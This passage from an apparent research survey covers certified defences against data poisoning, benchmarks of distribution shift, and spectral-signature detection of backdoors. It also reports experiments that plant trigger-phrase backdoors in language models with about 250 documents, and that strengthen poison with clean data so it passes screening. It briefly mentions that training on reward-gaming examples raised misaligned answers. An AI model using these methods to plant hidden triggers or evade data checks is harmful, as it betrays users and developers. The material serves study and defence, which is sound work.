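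The bound on the number of examples this requires grows as $(2/\gamma)^p$ for inputs in a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, which is 10 billion for $\gamma=0.2$ and $p=10$. In two dimensions, the number of examples a different algorithm needs grows only slightly faster than $\log(1/\gamma)$. But Blum and colleagues prove that exponential growth with the dimension is unavoidable in general. With $\gamma=1/8$ and 10,000 dimensions, keeping the attackable share near 6% can require more than $10^{32}$ examples.

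Adding a single training example can make a support vector machine, a standard method that chooses the boundary with the widest margin, misclassify a target. When the data has many dimensions, a target is usually far from all the training examples that share its label. The adversary can add one correctly labelled example of the other class that is closer to the target than any of those examples, which moves the boundary to the wrong side of the target.

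If the adversary can add at most $t$ examples, a learner can split the training data into $10t+1$ parts, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. This works for any class of finite VC dimension $d$. The required sample grows roughly as $dt/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted share of test points open to attack. The method also tolerates false labels. Requiring the added labels to be correct barely weakens the adversary in the worst case, because for some classes no learner can succeed with substantially less data even then.

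Blum and colleagues assume that the class contains the true rule, partly because it is otherwise unclear what a clean label means. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) also covers noisy data.

### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A large lead in a vote certifies that a prediction would not change, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every papaya bad is perfectly stable but wrong about the good ones. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives certificates of correctness instead. Its learner returns a label and a number of edits. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the class contains the true rule and the adversary made no more than that many edits.

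To certify a prediction for $x$, the learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes among those that label $x$ positive, then does the same among those that label $x$ negative. An ordinary ERM algorithm can find both if the learner adds enough copies of $x$ with the desired label to the training set each time. The learner predicts the label whose best hypothesis makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the best hypothesis for the other label makes $k$ mistakes. If the other label were correct, the true rule would disagree with at least $k$ training examples, all of them corrupted. The prediction is therefore correct if the adversary made at most $k-1$ edits.

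In the running example, suppose the class contains two rules that both label group A "good" but give group B different labels. If all 100 B examples are labelled "good", one rule makes no mistakes and the other makes 100, so the learner certifies "good" for B against 99 edits. An adversary who flips 50 of these labels creates a tie, and the learner abstains. An adversary who flips 60 makes the learner predict "bad", but with a certificate for only 59 edits. The certificate is still true, because the adversary made more edits than it covers.

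The adversary can remove a certificate with half as many edits as there are examples on which the two rules disagree. An input keeps its certificate under every attack at rate $\eta$ if all hypotheses that disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction $2\eta$ of the clean sample give that input the same label. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can protect more inputs. With 1% poison and plenty of data, more than 80% of inputs keep their certificates when the data are uniformly distributed in a nine-dimensional ball and the hypotheses are linear separators through its centre. Their bound on the uncertified share grows with the square root of the dimension, so it is useless beyond about 230 dimensions.

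Another problem is that a very flexible class may fit the training data perfectly with either label for $x$, which forces the learner to abstain even without poison. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this by making the certificate depend on the complexity of the true rule.

Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers 1 to 20, labelled positive up to 10 and negative above. The class contains every possible rule, and a rule's complexity is the number of times it switches between positive and negative. A rule that labels 5.5 negative and makes at most two training mistakes must switch at least three times. The learner can therefore certify 5.5 as positive if the adversary added at most two examples and the true rule switches fewer than three times. The user has to decide whether that limit on complexity is reasonable.

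Finding the best alternative hypothesis for every test input can require retraining the model each time. Blum and Saless avoid this in some cases, including rules on a line, by storing and reusing intermediate results.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) applies certificates to honest training data when the test inputs may change. Suppose the true rule is a threshold on a line, the highest negative training example is at 0.48, and the lowest positive one is at 0.52. Every threshold that fits the data labels 0.6 positive, so the learner can certify that label. If an attacker may have moved the input before the learner saw it, the learner can still certify the original input's label, provided the input moved by less than 0.08.

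The learner can also certify an input of 7, even if all the training inputs were between 0 and 1. Each certificate applies to a single input, so it remains valid under any test distribution if the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the class. The shift affects only how many test inputs are certified. All of them are certified if they lie between 2 and 3, where importance weighting would have no training examples to weight, and none are if they lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

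The poisoning certificates of 2022 also apply to individual inputs, so they remain valid under such a shift. But they rely heavily on the hypothesis class containing the true rule. If the true rule has a second switch at 5, the learner will certify the wrong label for 7, and no amount of training data between 0 and 1 could reveal the mistake.

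## Measured harm from natural shift and from poisoned data

The guarantees so far assume a known hypothesis class and a learner that can search it. Large neural networks rarely fit these assumptions, so researchers measure the harm instead. For distribution shift, they test a trained model on data from a different source. For poisoning, they corrupt a training set, train a model on it and see what changes.

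### How much of a drop comes from the shift

A model's accuracy can fall under a shift simply because the new data are harder. In the running example, ERM selects the uneven hypothesis, whose error is 4.8% on the training population and 16% on the test population, a gap of 11.2 percentage points. A learner with a sample from the test population would select the even hypothesis and still have an error of 10%, so only 6 of the 11.2 points come from training on the wrong population.

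In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, so the task is harder there even for a model trained on local images. Where they had enough labelled data, they separated this difficulty from the effect of the shift by comparing two models on the same test distribution, one of which had also trained on examples from it. For other datasets they had to use a cruder comparison, such as accuracy on held-out training data.

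The table shows percentage scores for five of the ten datasets. The last column gives the best result among three methods designed for distribution shift.

| Task and shift | Score without shift | ERM under shift | Best shift method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animal species, new camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Land use from satellites, later years and worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
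| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

The three methods were Group DRO, CORAL and invariant risk minimization (IRM). CORAL penalises features whose means and covariances differ between sources, and IRM penalises features for which different sources need different classifiers. The toxic comments dataset was the only one on which any of them improved much on ERM. It resembles the running example because every test group also appears in training and only the weight on each group changes, whereas a new hospital has no training examples to reweight.

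Koh and colleagues built their benchmark from datasets where natural shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out others, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations, so the benchmark doesn't estimate how often natural shifts are harmful.

Distribution shift can occur even when researchers carefully try to avoid it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The newest models had the smallest drops, although they should have had the largest if the cause were a decade of tuning models to the old test sets. Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models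 hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

These drops also limit how close the two distributions can be, since a model's error rate can't differ between them by more than their total variation distance. If the shift explains the whole drop on ImageNet, the distance is at least about 0.11.

### Shift results on newer models

Large pre-trained models have nearly closed the accuracy gap on some classic benchmarks. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a model is usually trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% for ordinary training on the pooled training styles, using features from a large version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images. The paper's own method for handling shift did not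 improve this result, but it raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with the smallest model from another family, DINOv2. CLIP's training data probably included many cartoons and sketches, so the fourth style may not have been new to the model.

Accuracy is still low on other benchmarks. On DomainNet, which covers six image styles, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists an average accuracy of 44.0% for ERM, 41.5% for CORAL and about 33% for Group DRO. ERM's accuracy on quick line drawings was 13.9%.

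Some reported gains shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. IB-ERM, a variant of ERM that limits how much information the features carry, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on a camera-trap benchmark, against 46.1% for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both and got 50.3% and 49.0%, which cuts the advantage from 10.3 points to 1.3. This agrees with an earlier finding, described in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), that carefully tuned ERM matches or beats prominent methods built for shift under standardised evaluation.

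Exceptions mostly involve groups that the training data contain but underrepresent. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) predicts income under a shift in education levels. ERM predicted correctly for only 8% of the worst group, and standard DRO did no better. The paper's method, which accounts for both the worst group and uncertainty about the data within each group, reached 61% and also had the best average accuracy.

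Pre-training alone doesn't solve this problem. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets. TabICL, a model pre-trained for tables, averaged 73.6% overall and 47.5% on the worst group. An ordinary neural network trained with ERM averaged 72.1% and 44.7%.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that every tabular foundation model it tested did worse on shifted data, but the gaps were often small. Models pre-trained on real tables had the largest average gap, about 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

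Pre-training data seems to matter more than model size for robustness. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the size of tissue-image models and their robustness to altered images, and attributed the differences mainly to pre-training diversity and model design. The type of classifier can also matter. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that classifiers that model what the inputs of each class look like did better under shift on CelebA and CivilComments than standard classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary data.

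*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies language models using real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. Another language model judged whether each model's answers were better than those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test setting.

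| Shift | Similarity of prompts (unshifted: 0.96) | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline average loss of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, so a slightly worse answer counts as much as a useless one. The measured amount of shift also predicts the harm poorly, since prompts from other user groups were the most similar to the training prompts but led to almost twice as many losses as prompts from later periods. This may be partly because the oracle for a later period also trained on the earlier months, so the two models being compared shared much of their data.

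*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds that show a potential advantage of DRO over ERM when the distribution changes, although DRO requires stronger regularization. In the experiments above, that advantage appears mainly when the method's assumed shift resembles the real one.

### A defence that the poison can move

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) wanted to know the most harm any attack could do, including attacks nobody had tried. Their defender removes outliers and then trains a support vector machine. The filter discards points too far from the centre of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class centres.

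In the first experiment, the defender knew the true class centres, computed from clean data. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and the attacker could add poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated upper bound on test error under any attack was about 7%, and the worst attack found reached 4%. The bound assumes that the model doesn't overfit and that the defender's filter removes few important clean points.

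A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. In that case, the same amount of poison raised the test error from 1% to 40%, because it moved the estimated centres and therefore the filter's boundaries. The defence still worked with 5% poison or less.

The 40% error is worse than the theoretical guarantee for ERM without any filter. If the best linear rule errs on 1% of the clean data, the earlier counting argument for malicious noise limits ERM's error on the clean examples to 31%. But ERM can be too slow to run, and a support vector machine minimises a different loss, which grows with how far a point lies on the wrong side.

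Even a filter that uses the true centres doesn't protect every dataset. For film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite this filter. The reviews had almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave an attacker far more room to keep the poison within the filter's limits.

### Spectral signatures

Distance from a centre is a weak test in high dimensions, which is why the spectral filter looks for directions of unusual variance. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied this idea to backdoors, the hidden triggers that poison can plant in a neural network. Their defence has five steps:

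1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the network's internal representation of every training example, taken from one of its last layers.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction, and remove the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples.
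5. Train a new network on the remaining data.

Training the first network amplifies the trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the poisoned label. As a result, poisoned examples end up far from clean ones in the network's representation. The same procedure failed on raw pixels because clean images vary too much.

Tran and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In their main results, the network trained on this data misclassified between 74% and 99.9% of test images containing the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, too few to sustain the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

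They also proved a condition under which the method works. If the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and a share $\eta$ of the class is poisoned, the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation should be at least

$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{\eta}.$$

The guarantee requires the two averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart with 5% poison and about $77\sigma$ apart with 0.1% poison. Rare poison is therefore harder to guarantee against, although the method may still work when the averages are closer together.

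Unlike the general spectral filter, this one removes points only once. It needs an estimate of how many points are poisoned, but removing too many seems to do little harm on this dataset. Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies it for models of program code, where all the attacks tested could succeed every time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

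The defence can fail if the poison distorts the representation, and Bahng and Zhang call protection against this an open problem. The proof for the spectral filter does not cover this case because it treats the clean points as fixed. An attacker who distorts the representation can move the clean points too, much as the poison moved the class centres in the 2017 experiment.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

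Most earlier work on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption attacking them takes more poisoned documents and is less practical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter at each size, a standard ratio, and half or double that amount for some models.

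The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. 100 poisoned documents were not enough to insert it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

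The team then resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, this time with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack's success.

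Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so their experiments do not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The backdoor behaviours were simple, and the largest model was small by current standards.

### Budgeting by fraction or by count

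The result is consistent with theories that measure corruption by the fraction $\eta$. For the largest model, $\eta$ is 0.00016%, so a guarantee of $2\eta$ would allow an average error of 0.00032% on clean data. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model that fails on every triggered prompt can still satisfy this guarantee. A backdoor combines poisoning with a distribution shift, because the attacker corrupts the training data and later supplies unusual test inputs.

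Adding clean data does not always dilute a backdoor, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose the attacker adds 10 mislabelled examples from a third group, C, that never occurs in the honest data. The corrupted fraction $\eta$ is about 1% with 1,000 honest examples and about 0.001% with a million, but in both cases all the examples from group C are mislabelled.

Another possible explanation comes from the theory of targeted attacks, in which the attackable share grows with both $\eta$ and the flexibility of the hypothesis class. Larger models in the main experiments had more data but also more parameters, so the two effects could cancel. But the number of poisoned examples still determined success when the amount of clean data changed and model size stayed fixed, so growing flexibility can't be the whole explanation.

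A developer worried about backdoors should therefore plan for an absolute number of poisoned documents, though a fraction of the dataset is still a suitable measure for average error. Some defences already use absolute counts, but they are resource-intensive at this scale. Certifying a prediction against 250 added documents by majority vote requires at least 501 models trained on separate parts of the data. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that leaves about half a billion tokens per model.

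The poisoned fraction also affects detection. If 0.00016% of the examples in a class were poisoned, the condition for spectral signatures would require the clean and poisoned averages to be about $1{,}900\sigma$ apart. A fixed number of poisoned examples may therefore remain effective but become harder to find as the dataset grows.

### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it generate lists of numbers from prompts that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had generated without the German instruction, from prompts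 that mentioned other names or none. With the added lists, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

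The researchers explain this with a regression model, simplified here. Each poisoned example has two features that could account for the German, the number task and the name. Suppose the task is more prominent, with a value of 3 while the name has a value of 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights on the task and the name, the predicted strength of the trait on poisoned examples is $3a+b$, which should equal 1. Regularization favours the smallest $a^2+b^2$, which gives $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. The task then contributes 0.9 of the prediction, and an ordinary question that mentions Michael triggers the trait at a strength of only 0.1.

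Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push $a$ towards zero. The model must then predict the trait from the name alone, so $b$ rises towards 1. With $k$ poisoned examples and regularization strength $\lambda$, $b$ reaches only $k/(k+\lambda)$. This fits the finding that the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

The effect also occurs with poisoned data other than hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 marked digits mislabelled as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits raised the share of marked test digits from other classes that it misclassified from 10% to 61%. In another experiment, the poisoned data were examples of gaming a grading criterion, under a prompt that asked for this behaviour. Adding ordinary answers under a normal prompt raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 6.7% to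 15.7% when the model was tested with the original prompt.

Gemma-3-4b-it behaved differently when given more data. It learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, with a rate of 74% in one run, so contrast with clean lists isn't always necessary.

In the theory, more corruption never helps the learner, because an adversary with a larger budget can always leave some of it unused. The peak at 30% is consistent with this, since an attacker who controlled the whole dataset could also supply the contrasting clean examples. The experiment shows that the danger of a set of examples can't be estimated by training on that set alone, so harmful training data can pass screening.

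### What the two kinds of experiment show about each other

An accuracy drop under natural shift can't be converted into a contamination rate. The drop on ImageNet gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance between the original and shifted data, so it can't show how many edits an adversary would need to cause the same harm. Natural shifts also aren't optimised to do damage, so a model that handles new hospitals or new drawing styles well may still contain a backdoor.

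Poisoning experiments are equally poor at predicting harm from natural shift. The backdoored image classifiers kept their normal accuracy on ordinary test images, and the trigger doesn't occur naturally. Testing one attack also gives only a lower limit on the possible harm. The attack with 100 poisoned documents failed, but a better one might succeed with 100 or fewer. The 7% bound from 2017, by contrast, covers every attack within its assumptions.

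The percentages are not comparable either. A 23-point loss of accuracy at a new hospital affects ordinary patients, while a 72% rate of German answers applies only to questions that mention one name. The harm from a backdoor depends on how often someone uses the trigger and what the model then does.

Experiments that vary both threats on the same data are more informative about how they interact. The COMPAS experiment with flipped labels did this and showed that training for the worst group can make a model more sensitive to corruption. The number-list experiment also involves both threats, though less obviously. The researchers fine-tuned the model on lists and tested it on conversational questions, which were unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. If they had tested it only on more lists, they would probably have seen numbers and no German.
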